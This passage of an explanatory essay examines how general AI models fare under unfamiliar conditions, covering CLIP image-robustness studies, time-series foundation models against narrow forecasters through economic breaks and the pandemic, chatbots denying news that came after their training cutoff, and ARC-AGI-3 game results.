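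A much larger gain came in 2021 from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with text from 400 million captioned images on the web. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible answers, without training on that particular task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) compared its accuracy on ImageNet with its accuracy on seven shifted collections, including sketches and objects in unusual positions. The gap was up to 75% smaller than for standard ImageNet models. Fitting CLIP's classifier to ImageNet's labelled photographs raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on the shifted collections. CLIP's robustness seemed to come from its broad training and to be lost when it was fitted to a narrower dataset.

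Radford and colleagues were cautious about this result. CLIP scored only 88% on a classic set of handwritten digits, worse than a very simple statistical model working directly on the pixels. They searched the training data and found almost no similar images. They concluded that CLIP did little to solve the underlying problem. It relied on the training data being so varied that every new image would be familiar, which they called "a naive assumption".

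"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" compared CLIP with five people who had to identify 37 breeds of cat and dog and could answer "I don't know". CLIP was right 93.5% of the time and the people 53.7%. After seeing one example of each breed, the people reached 75.7%, and nearly all of the improvement was on photographs they had been unsure about. CLIP's accuracy, by contrast, tended to fall when a classifier fitted to a few examples replaced the written descriptions. The people were less accurate than CLIP, but they were better at recognising the limits of their knowledge and learned more from a single example.

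### Tracing the gain to the training data

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, any of which might have made it robust. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five explanations in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. For one test, they recovered the original captions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained some models on the images with these captions and others on the same images with the usual category labels. The models trained with captions were no more robust than those trained with labels. CLIP's robustness came mainly from the variety of its training images, and the size of the training set and the training method contributed little or nothing.

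Variety in the training images could help by teaching a model features that work on unfamiliar images, or simply by including images like those in the tests. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP's accuracy hardly fell, which seemed to favour the first explanation.

Several of the same researchers then challenged that interpretation in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that deleting near-copies of a test sketch leaves millions of other sketches in the training data. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used 13,000 of them to train software to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. The pruned training set from 2023 still contained at least 11 million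 renditions.

They then trained one version of CLIP on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million images chosen at random from the web. On renditions, the version trained only on photographs scored 17.8% and the other scored 39.6%. The photograph-only version scored slightly higher on photographs, so it was not simply a worse model. They concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new kinds of image.

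That conclusion is a little too strong for their results. An accuracy of 17.8% is well above chance with so many possible answers. The researchers also found that a model trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them. Training on more photographs therefore made a new style easier to learn, though it was a poor substitute for examples of that style.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues separated the two effects more precisely in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained CLIP models on different mixtures of images, then tested them on sketches of a fixed set of categories.

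| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other categories among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of categories not among the possible answers | 36.9% |
| Training that included sketches of the tested categories | 44.3% |

Adding other styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points even with no sketches in the training data, so some of the benefit was generalization. Adding sketches raised accuracy another 14.2 points. Sketches of unrelated categories accounted for almost half of that second gain, which suggests that the model could combine what it had learned about sketches with what it had learned about dogs, for example, from photographs and paintings.

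Partial experience could also mislead the model. Accuracy fell slightly when the training data included sketches of some of the possible categories but not the ones in the test. The researchers suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to a category it had seen sketched.

With rough doodles, the model almost completely failed to combine styles and categories it had learned separately. In one version of the experiment, it identified 50.7% of doodles from categories it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles from categories it had seen only in several other styles. The network processed doodles less like it processed other styles, so what it learned about one was less useful for the other.

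### Newer tests of unfamiliar images

Testing a web-trained model on something new has become difficult because the web contains so many kinds of images, including the blurred and grainy pictures that were unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that are very unlikely to occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from bent vertical lines or from a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds.

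The models' accuracy fell much more steeply than on the older distortions. Yet the best models matched the best people on three of the new distortions and did much better on the other three, though people still did better on the most extreme version of the vertical lines. This is good evidence that broad training can help with images that really are unfamiliar. The comparison also shows that a steep fall can be misleading, since people found the distortions hard too.

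Further training on the distortions restored most of one large model's lost accuracy and barely reduced its accuracy on ordinary images. Its average across the six distortions rose from about 57% to 88%, still well below its 99% on ordinary images. But this required more than 336,000 labelled examples. The researchers could produce as many as they liked because they had designed the distortions, whereas in a real emergency there may be very few examples at first.

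Evidence from medical imaging also supports broad training. *nnFoundation* (2026) compared two versions of a radiology model, one trained first on a wide range of scans and one trained from scratch for the task. On scans like those in the task's training data, they scored almost the same, 0.882 and 0.876 out of 1. On scans from a centre not included in that data, the broadly trained version scored 0.833 and the other 0.796. Because the two were nearly equal on familiar scans, this is a real gain in robustness, although some of the scans used in the broad training may have resembled those from the new centre.

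A broad model can also fail to connect things it has learned separately. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) examines models that join a vision network to a language network. The combined model failed to recognise a concept if it was missing from the paired images and text used to connect the two networks, even though each network had already learned it. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues expect this kind of problem to persist as models grow, because images and text contain different information. A concept's presence in the training data may therefore be weak evidence that the model can use it.

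### Better generalization or fewer surprises

A general model can do well after a shift because it generalizes better, or because fewer conditions are new to it. Let q be the share of cases in the new conditions that resemble something in the training data. Then

error = q × (error on cases with a precedent) + (1 − q) × (error on cases without one)

Broad training can lower total error by raising q or by lowering the error on cases without a precedent. The table compares three imaginary models, each with a 5% error rate on cases with a precedent. In the familiar shift, the narrow model and the one that generalizes better have precedents for half the cases, and the one with wider coverage has them for 90%. In the unprecedented shift, no model has a precedent for any case.

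| Model | Error on cases without a precedent | Total error, familiar shift | Total error, unprecedented shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40% | 22.5% | 40% |
| General, with wider coverage | 40% | 8.5% | 40% |
| General, with better generalization | 12% | 8.5% | 12% |

In the familiar shift, the two general models perform equally well, so a test made from such shifts cannot distinguish them. People who used them through years of minor changes would also trust them equally. In the unprecedented shift, the model with wider coverage is no better than the narrow one. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, similarly distinguishes systems that absorb a greater range of disruptions from systems with the adaptive capacity to keep working when challenged.

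Real models probably benefit from both, as the sketch experiments suggest. Real events are rarely entirely new, and even a lockdown has partial precedents. How well a model performs then depends on how well it can combine the familiar parts, which CLIP partly did with sketches but failed to do with doodles.

Deciding what counts as a precedent is difficult. *OODBench* (2026) describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data as ill-defined for models trained on varied collections. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robotics, warns that even an "unseen cup" may resemble examples from a robot model's earlier training. It recommends that developers report the objects, scenes and instructions included in that training.

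The image experiments are also limited to covariate shift, since a sketch of a dog is still a dog. Concept shifts, such as the weaker link between fever and sepsis, were an important part of what went wrong in 2020. Broad training data from before a change and skill at recognising familiar objects in new forms don't guarantee that a model will handle a concept shift.

Researchers can ensure that test conditions are new by withholding them from training, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, but this requires training a model from scratch. They can invent conditions, as Li and colleagues did, but these stop being new once they enter the training data. They can also use events that happened after training ended. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's CLIP, trained on data up to 2020, was about 8% less accurate at matching images and text from 2021 and 2022 than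 more recently trained models. Starting again took 2.5 times as much computing as continuing to train an existing model on new data mixed with some old data. But most of what appears online in a given year resembles what came before, so a harder test needs a sudden change after training ends. Some tests of forecasting models try to provide one.

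## Whether general forecasting models withstand breaks better than narrow ones

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison than image recognition, because a general model and a narrow one can predict the same numbers through the same break. A *narrow forecaster*, such as the French electricity model, predicts one quantity from its own history and a few fixed inputs. A *time-series foundation model* learns from many series, such as traffic counts, sales and temperatures, and then forecasts a new series without being fitted to it.

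Published comparisons give mixed results. General models have done well around some economic downturns, but most have failed to beat a good specialist model in financial markets. It is still unclear how they would have performed in March 2020, because most of the studies used models that may have been trained on data from the pandemic. The one study that ruled this out did not score forecasts for the first half of 2020.

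### How a general model forecasts a new series

With a narrow model, a forecaster first estimates the model's parameters from the history of the series and then uses them to predict. A general model skips the first step. Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BISTRO*, describe the difference in roughly this way:

narrow forecast = f(x, θ(x))

general forecast = g(x, W)

Here x is the history of the series, θ(x) are the parameters estimated from that history, and W is a large set of numbers that the developers fixed beforehand by training on other series.

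One of the simplest narrow models is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), which economists still find hard to beat. It assumes that a series drifts back to its long-run average, m:

forecast h months ahead = m + φ^h × (latest value − m)

Suppose inflation has averaged 2%, φ is 0.9 and the latest reading is 5%. The model then forecasts 4.7% for next month and 2.85% for a year ahead. Several more readings of 5% would hardly change these forecasts, because the estimates of m and φ come from decades of data.

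Most general models are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts the history into short blocks and gives each block a score, s, for how relevant it is to the forecast. It then converts the scores into weights:

weight of block j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s) over all blocks)

If three blocks score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight and the others share the rest equally. The network combines the blocks according to these weights and repeats the process through several layers. The scoring rule in W stays fixed, but the weights depend on the data, so they can change immediately when the latest block looks unlike the old ones. Koyuncu and colleagues argue that this lets the model adapt to sudden breaks without re-estimation.

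To train such a model, developers hide the end of a series, have the network predict it, and adjust W to reduce the error. They repeat this for many series. Many models predict several quantiles instead of a single number. If q is the predicted quantile at level τ and y is the outcome, the penalty is τ × (y − q) when the outcome is higher and (1 − τ) × (q − y) when it is lower. At the 90% level, the penalty is 9 for an outcome 10 units above the prediction and 1 for an outcome 10 units below, so training pushes q up until only about one outcome in ten exceeds it. Users could then treat a widening gap between the low and high quantiles as a sign that the forecast has become less certain.

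### Experience of breaks and expectations of continuity

A general model can learn from thousands of breaks, real or artificial, while a narrow model's history may contain none. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) trained a small model on about ten million artificial series. Some had sudden steps or short spikes, and others switched between two regimes with different averages and volatility.

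General models can also take in more kinds of information. *Chronos-2 From Univariate to Universal Forecasting* (Guerron, 2026) presents a model from Amazon that accepts related series and outside inputs, including those whose future values are known, such as holidays. A user could add an input that is 0 before a lockdown and 1 afterwards. As with the mobility data of 2020, this input would help only if the model also had examples in which it varies, perhaps from a region that had already locked down.

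A language model could go further and read the announcement of a lockdown. So far, the evidence on language models as economic forecasters is discouraging. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT to forecast American inflation. It did about as well as standard methods on past periods, when told to use only what was known at the time, but its forecasts of the future were largely inaccurate and out of date. A model that partly remembered the past periods would produce this pattern, so tests on past data may overstate how well language models forecast. The result doesn't rule out that a model with good access to the news would react quickly to a lockdown.

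Broad training may also teach a model to expect continuity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that demand has long been 100 and suddenly falls to 80. In the model's training series, 20% of such drops were permanent. The others were blips, with a 50% chance of ending each day. The best forecast for a month ahead, when almost any blip would be over, is

forecast = 100 − 20 × (probability that the drop is permanent)

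That probability is 20% after one low reading, 50% after three and 80% after five. The table compares the resulting forecasts with those of a model trained on series whose drops were mostly permanent, and with those of two simple narrow rules.

| Low readings so far | General model, 20% of drops permanent in training | General model, 80% permanent | Average of the last 60 days | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
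| 1 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 99.7 | 80 |
| 3 | 90.0 | 81.2 | 99.0 | 80 |
| 5 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 98.3 | 80 |
| 8 | 80.6 | 80.0 | 97.3 | 80 |

If the drop is permanent, both general models adapt much faster than the 60-day average, but the simplest rule, repeating the latest value, adapts fastest. That rule would do badly in ordinary times, when four drops in five are temporary. How fast a general model reacts therefore depends on the mix of breaks in its training, and no mix is right for every break. Discussing Guerron's presentation, Ravazzolo (2026), in *Discussion of the paper "From Univariate to Universal Forecasting"*, cautioned that Chronos-2 is limited by the diversity of the artificial series in its training.

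### Evidence from economic crises

In tests on New Zealand data, general models lost accuracy during rapid shocks but regained it sooner than narrow ones. Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Chronos (an earlier Amazon model), TimeGPT and MOIRAI on annual growth in GDP and in three broad sectors. The quarterly data ran from 1999 to 2024, and the models received only each series' own past. The narrow competitors included a rule that repeats the latest value, a standard statistical model and two models used by the country's central bank. The general models matched or beat such methods in both calm and volatile periods.

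This finding rests on only eight quarters of data from the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. Using annual growth also makes it harder to judge how quickly a model recovered. If output falls from 100 to 90 and is back at 100 a year later, annual growth goes from −10% to +11%, so a single lockdown causes two large swings. The second is much easier to foresee, and a model that forecast it well could appear to have recovered quickly from the first.

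Results from American data are similar. According to Carriero and colleagues, a working paper by Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang (2026) compared Chronos-2 with a Bayesian vector autoregression, a standard model in which each economic variable depends on the recent past of all the others. Chronos-2 was more accurate on average, and its advantage was largest in crises. Guerron-Quintana is also an academic adviser to Amazon, so an independent replication would be useful. More seriously, the study did not rule out that Chronos-2 had been trained on data from the crises used to test it.

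Carriero and colleagues designed their own model, MACROCAST, to rule this out. They first trained it only on artificial series. For each month from August 1999 to December 2024, they fine-tuned it on further artificial series that imitated the economic data that had been published by that month, and had it forecast 123 American series. The table shows each model's typical error one month ahead divided by that of an AR(1), so a figure below 1 means the model was more accurate than the AR(1).

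| Model | Median of all 123 series | Employment | Unemployment rate | Central bank's interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 0.991 | 0.855 | 0.814 | 1.557 |
| Factor model | 0.979 | 0.873 | 0.938 | 1.576 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.977 | 0.849 | 0.811 | 0.874 |
| MOIRAI 2 (small version) | 0.983 | 0.807 | 0.817 | 0.896 |
| MACROCAST | 0.971 | 0.747 | 0.958 | 0.863 |

On the typical series, the general models gain only two or three percent, about the same as the factor model, which summarises many series in a few common trends. The general models do much better on employment. On interest rates, they do far better than the two multivariate narrow models, although Carriero and colleagues note that the way they transformed the rates put the vector autoregression at a disadvantage.

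MACROCAST's advantage over the AR(1) was greatest around the recession of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008–09. In the calm years of the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019, the AR(1) was hard to beat. MACROCAST could not have memorized either downturn, so the timing of its gains is the best evidence that a general model can do better when conditions change abruptly. But Carriero and colleagues tracked performance over time only against the AR(1), which adapts slowly, and a narrow model built to adapt might have gained as much.

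The advantage also reversed when the American central bank raised interest rates steadily in 2022 and 2023. MACROCAST's forecasts of the rate were substantially worse than those of the AR(1), a simpler model that tracked the almost fixed path of the rises well. Both these rises and the rate cuts of 2008–09 were large departures from what came before, but the general model was much better than the AR(1) at forecasting the cuts and much worse at forecasting the rises.

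Extra information may matter as much as broad training. *Chronos-2* (2026) tests its model on the components of German consumer prices from 2021 to 2025, a period that began with a surge in inflation. The model did about as well as good statistical methods when it forecast each component from its own past, and significantly better when it could use the related components. A narrow model can use related series too, so a comparison that gave only the general model this information would exaggerate the value of generality.

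### Evidence from markets and faulty data

Specialist models have held up well in financial markets. Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, compared nine general models with eight econometric ones on 50 assets: 40 American shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The task was to forecast volatility, meaning how much a price moves around, one day, one week and one month ahead. The main benchmark, Log-HAR, works with logarithms of past volatility:

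next day's volatility = c + a₁ × (latest day) + a₂ × (average of the last week) + a₃ × (average of the last month)

Six of the nine general models did not beat Log-HAR at any of the three horizons. Only the smallest, Tiny Time Mixers, beat it at every horizon, and its loss (a measure of error) one day ahead was just 1.6% lower than Log-HAR's. The worst general model's loss was about 54% higher than Log-HAR's. As Brini concludes, the choice of general model mattered more than the choice between a general model and an econometric one. A simple average of Tiny Time Mixers and Log-HAR matched the best single model, because the two made different errors.

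The formula suggests that a narrow model can cope with a jump in volatility because its inputs include the latest day's volatility, which raises the next day's forecast without retraining. Several general models forecast lower volatility than Log-HAR did. They were more accurate by the usual squared error, but not by Brini's main measure, which penalises a forecast that is too low more heavily than one that is too high. An investor who wants protection from a crash would probably prefer Brini's measure.

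Brini's averages cover many years of ordinary trading as well as the shock of 2020, so they are weak evidence about the first days of a crisis. If the general models were trained on any data from the test period, that should have helped them, but most still lost. Results against general models are therefore easier to trust than results in their favour. A much smaller study, a student thesis by Kourntidis on Microsoft's share price, is consistent with this. It found that simple methods did best in the downturn of 2022, which it considered the crisis least likely to have been in the general models' training data.

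General models also did badly in a test with deliberately damaged data. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on histories with four kinds of fault, such as a sensor failure that spreads to other readings, or gaps in the data around a change of regime. They placed each fault in a part of the history especially important for the forecast. The general models were the most accurate on clean data but the most fragile when the data were faulty. One model had the second-lowest error on clean data and the highest on faulty data.

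This does not show that general models would fail in a pandemic. Zhao and colleagues changed only the history and scored each forecast against the true future, so a model did well if it ignored the strange readings. In March 2020 the strange readings were correct, and a model needed to follow them. In the earlier example, demand suddenly falls from 100 to 80. If a broken meter caused the fall, demand will still be 100, so a forecast of 96 is wrong by 4 and one of 84 by 16. If a lockdown caused it, demand will stay at 80, and the same forecasts are wrong by 16 and 4. The fragility in this test could even be a side effect of the responsiveness that a lockdown requires, though nobody has shown that the same models would do well in one.

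A forecasting system in use needs to handle both real changes and faulty data, and on the first day it may not be able to tell them apart from the numbers alone. Grid operators in 2020 didn't have to wonder whether their meters had failed, because they could see that the shops were closed.

### Models that have already seen the pandemic

The simplest experiment would be to give today's general models the data up to early March 2020 and see what they forecast. For many models, the result would be hard to interpret because their training data contain the events of the test or consequences of those events, a problem called *leakage*. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (Hyndman, 2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues (2025) of 401 datasets used across 22 general forecasting models. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any model.

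Hyndman points out that a model can learn about a test series indirectly even when that series is removed from its training data, because different series share the same shocks, such as covid-19. For example, a model might be trained on French electricity demand up to 2021 but not on German demand. Its training data would include the sudden fall in March 2020 and the gradual recovery that followed. Given the same fall in the German data, it could forecast a similar recovery, although no forecaster had that example at the time.

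Economic data are another source of leakage because statistical agencies revise their first estimates. Carriero and colleagues cite research in which revisions to estimates of economic growth averaged more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A model trained on the revised figures uses more accurate data about the past than anyone had when the forecast was due.

The strongest-looking result on a recent break has this problem. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, fine-tuned MOIRAI on economic data from 63 economies to make a model called BISTRO. *BISTRO* (2026) tests the model on the American inflation surge of 2021. In March, before the surge, BISTRO, MOIRAI and an AR(1) all forecast that inflation would settle near 2%. In June, after inflation had risen, the AR(1) forecast a gradual return to the average and MOIRAI a faster fall, while BISTRO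 correctly forecast that high inflation would last longer. In December BISTRO forecast a further rise, which was close to what happened.

According to a footnote, BISTRO's training data included this period, but the model did not simply recall the answer. The footnote gives two reasons: the training series had no labels and showed monthly changes, while the test used annual ones, and a model with perfect recall would have predicted the surge exactly. A model can still benefit from leakage without perfect recall. Prices rose in many countries at about the same time, so BISTRO could have learned that a jump of this shape tends to persist.

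The BIS also tested BISTRO on years it had kept out of the fine-tuning data (1995, 2005, 2015, and 2023 to 2024). The model beat the AR(1) in most cases, especially at longer horizons. But for the first three tests, the training data included later years, which forecasters at the time could not have used. Only the 2023 to 2024 test had no later economic data in the fine-tuning, and in that test BISTRO made quite large errors for Britain and New Zealand.

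MOIRAI failed to recognise persistent inflation in 2021, despite having learned from over 27 billion observations. Koyuncu and colleagues put the economic and financial share of that data at about 0.1%. Broad training was still useful, because the BIS got weaker results when it trained the same design on economic data alone. The best version had both broad training and relevant examples.

Relevant examples can also improve a narrow model's forecasts. Stevanovic (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, found that forecasts of American inflation failed in 2021 mainly because the models' data came from decades with few supply shocks, and less because of the models' form. Re-estimating a model on the 1970s, when supply shocks had pushed prices up, was one of three adjustments that substantially closed the gap between forecast and actual inflation. The right decade is easier to choose in hindsight, though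 a general model might draw on the relevant period automatically. But most economic records contain no earlier period comparable to the pandemic lockdowns.

MACROCAST avoids both forms of leakage, but its developers excluded forecasts for January to June 2020 because they feared that the extreme figures would distort the comparison. This is a reasonable concern when errors are squared. If a model makes 300 forecasts with an error of 1 and six with an error of 30, the six account for 95% of the total squared error, so the average would mostly measure performance in those six months. But those months are the most important in the data for judging how general models withstand a break.

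### Marking the break

Some of a general model's advantage may come from recognising quickly that a break has happened. A person could give a narrow model the same information. In the invented example, the 60-day average would still forecast 96.7 ten days after the fall, because only ten of its 60 readings are new. If an engineer marked the date of the fall and discarded all earlier readings, the average would drop to 80. The general model had almost reached 80 by the eighth day, so the mark would barely change its forecast by then. Comparing the models without marking the break could therefore overstate how much a general model would help an organisation that already knows about the break.

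In the first days after a break, a mark showing its date is more useful if it also indicates that the change will last. After one low reading, the cautious general model forecast 96 because it assigned a higher probability to a blip than to a lasting fall. The date alone would not change that forecast, since the fall is already visible in the data. A reliable notice that shops will be closed for two months would justify a forecast of 80 immediately. In France, engineers knew from the lockdown date both when the change began and that it would last.

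However, a mark helps only if the model can use it, and current general models may not be able to. MOIRAI's inflation forecasts did not change when the BIS gave it four different paths for the price of oil. BISTRO's forecasts did respond to oil prices, but it needed a suitable history to forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate from the actual path of inflation. Given data from 2011 to 2022, when rates were mostly very low, it forecast rates near zero despite high inflation, but given data going back to 1986, it correctly forecast a sharp rise. Marking a lockdown might likewise achieve little unless the model was trained on similar marks or is given examples from elsewhere.

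### A fair test on 2020

Researchers could still run a good test of the models on the pandemic by retraining them without data from 2020 or later. This takes little compute for small models. MACROCAST's initial training took about a day on one graphics processor, and each monthly fine-tuning run took nine minutes. Its public release, *MacroCast*, contains a separate version for each data release used in fine-tuning. A version from February 2020 would be a natural starting point.

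The test should separate several possible benefits of a general model, which requires more than one comparison.

| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| A general model against the same design trained only on the target's history | The value of broad training |
| A general model trained with artificial breaks against one trained without them | The value of having seen breaks |
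| Every model with and without the lockdown date | The value of knowing that conditions have changed |
| Every model with and without data from places that locked down earlier | The value of a close precedent |

The narrow models in the comparison should include methods designed to adapt, such as the filters that worked in France, and a rule that repeats the latest value. Hyndman notes that studies of general models often compare them with poorly tuned statistical methods, which are easy to beat. All models should receive the same data at the same time, in the form agencies first published.

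Even if its training excluded pandemic data, MACROCAST could still benefit from hindsight. Its artificial steps and spikes come from generators that other researchers published between 2024 and 2026. The generators use no real economic series, but their designers knew what had happened in 2020, which may have influenced the shapes they included. A stricter test would choose the mix of artificial breaks using only earlier crises, such as those of 2001 and 2008, before anyone looked at results for 2020.

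The researchers should report errors by the number of days or weeks since the break, because an average over the year can hide very large errors in the first two weeks. They should also check whether about 80% of outcomes fall between each model's 10% and 90% quantiles. If that range widened enough after the break to keep the share near 80%, users could have seen that the forecast had become less reliable. They would not have had adequate warning if the share fell to, say, 30% in the first week of lockdown. Carriero and colleagues scored only MACROCAST's central forecasts, so their results don't show whether its range widens enough.

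General models would show an advantage if their errors grew less in the first weeks of a break than those of the best adaptive narrow methods given the same information, without losing much accuracy in ordinary months. If they did better only when they received data from places already in lockdown, that would suggest that good precedents mattered more than generality.

Even a well-designed test on 2020 would cover only one shock. Testing more series helps only to a limited extent, because the same event affects them all. If the difference between two models' errors has a correlation of r between any two of n series, its average is about as reliable as an average over n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent series. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 series are equivalent to about two independent series.

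Data from more breaks would help much more than data from more series, and future breaks have the advantage that no model can have learned from them. Organisers could have general and narrow models forecast thousands of series every day and lock in the forecasts before the outcomes arrive, as Alam and colleagues did on a small scale for inflation. Another pandemic may be a long way off, but factories close, taxes change and suppliers fail every year, so a public record of these forecasts could become informative fairly soon.

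## Language models and driverless cars outside familiar conditions

Unlike the time-series foundation models of the previous section, a language model can read the order that imposes a lockdown. How much this helps depends on whether only the problem is new or the rules that govern it have also changed since the model was trained.

### New problems and changed rules

AI systems have become very good at new problems under known rules. In 2026 Fable, a model made by Anthropic, helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was that a function built from polynomials can be exactly undone by another such function if a certain number calculated from its slopes is the same everywhere and isn't zero. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force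 would have been highly unlikely to find it.

Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model could not have copied the answer. But the way polynomials work has not changed since mathematicians first posed the question, so everything the model had learned about them was still true. Anyone could also check a candidate answer immediately with routine algebra.

When the rules change, something the model learned correctly becomes false. An AI system that reasons perfectly from last year's tax code will get this year's tax wrong, and better reasoning will not help unless something leads it to question whether that code still applies. Once the system has the new code, mathematical skill does help, because working out what a company owes is again a new problem under known rules. Finding out that the code has changed may be harder.

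In unfamiliar conditions, a language model has an advantage that no forecaster of 2020 had. If a grid operator had asked a current model, on the eve of the French lockdown, to forecast the following week's electricity demand, the model could have read the closure order, looked up how Italian demand had changed, and inferred that every weekday would resemble a Saturday. To do this, the model has to search when its knowledge may be out of date, accept surprising findings, and revise everything that depends on the old facts.

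### Events after the training cutoff

Developers train a language model on text collected up to some date, called the *training cutoff*. The model's parameters contain no information about later events, so a search tool or a user has to supply it.

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered that the United States had not invaded and that Maduro had not been captured. Wired said such answers were expected from models with a training cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024.

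*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) disputes that explanation. The magazine's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so they concluded that the cutoff was not the obstacle. OpenAI says search is available to all ChatGPT's models by default, but searching is slow and expensive, so chatbots use an automatic procedure to decide which questions need it. That procedure had probably misjudged this question the first time.

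The comparison is imperfect because far more had been written about the raid by 5 January than in its first hours. But ChatGPT first answered with a flat denial, when it could have warned that its information was old. A model can give that warning without searching if it knows the current date and its training cutoff.

Perplexity's chatbot, which is built around web search, also gave Wired a denial. A spokesman said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power to answer it. This is a bad way to handle unprecedented events, because a true report of one can look like a hoax, and the system then does the least checking when its training is least useful.

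A little arithmetic shows why some suspicion is reasonable and why it can go too far. Evidence should change the odds that a report is true as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the report is true) / (chance of it if the report is false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's training data lead it to assign a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a report like the one about Maduro. If a user pastes in an article, which could be forged, that evidence might be ten times more likely if the report is true than if it is false. This raises the probability to only about 1%. If the model instead finds the story on a reliable news site, the evidence might be 1,000 times more likely if the report is true, which raises the probability to 50%. A second, independent report of the same quality raises it to 99.9%. Chatbots do not literally do this calculation, but one that treats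 every source as a possible forgery will never accept a surprising fact, however many articles it sees.

Something like this may have happened to a user of Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. In *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, posted on a Microsoft help forum four months after the raid, Coleman (2026) complained that Copilot called the capture fake news. When Coleman supplied links to the New York Times and the Department of Defense, it replied that the sites were not real. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (In That Howling Infinite, 2026), a blog post, reproduces a similar argument from April, which also covered news about the New York politician Zohran Mamdani. When the blogger returned to the subject on 22 May, the chatbot said it needed to correct its earlier responses.

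These are individual users' accounts, and people rarely post about a chatbot that got the news right, so the accounts show that such denials happen but not how often. In Coleman's case, access to the relevant pages apparently did not prevent the denial.

The Maduro questions were also unusually easy in one respect, because each question named the event and a single search could answer it. When an AI agent is asked to draft a supply contract, the request may not mention that a tariff changed last week, and the agent could treat the old tariff as current. A developer could have the agent look up every tariff, price and law it relies on, but that takes time and money, and the agent would still have to identify which of its assumptions can go out of date.

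### Games with unstated rules

Researchers can test how well a model copes with unfamiliar rules by giving it a game without instructions. ARC Prize, an organisation that designs AI tests, does this with a collection of turn-based games called ARC-AGI-3. A player has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan a way to win. The designers tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

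Very recently, language models still could not work out unfamiliar games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Models commonly identified the effect of a single action correctly but misunderstood the game as a whole. They also abandoned correct ideas or kept wrong ones.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a very different result for a later model. GPT-6 Astra scored up to 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games, and reached 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's own way of managing long conversations. The table gives its scores at each level of reasoning effort.

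| Reasoning effort | Model keeps only the notes it chooses to write | Model's earlier reasoning also stays available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns show the same model, but they differ in how much of what it has worked out about a game remains available on later turns. The French engineers adapted their electricity model by changing its coefficients, but a language model in use normally keeps the same parameters and adapts through the text and reasoning it carries forward. An organisation that clears an agent's memory every night may therefore remove much of the agent's ability to cope with new conditions.

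At maximum effort, and with its earlier reasoning available, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. In a separate setup, it could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols as it discovered them. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen, a kind of check that hospitals and lenders often lacked in 2020.

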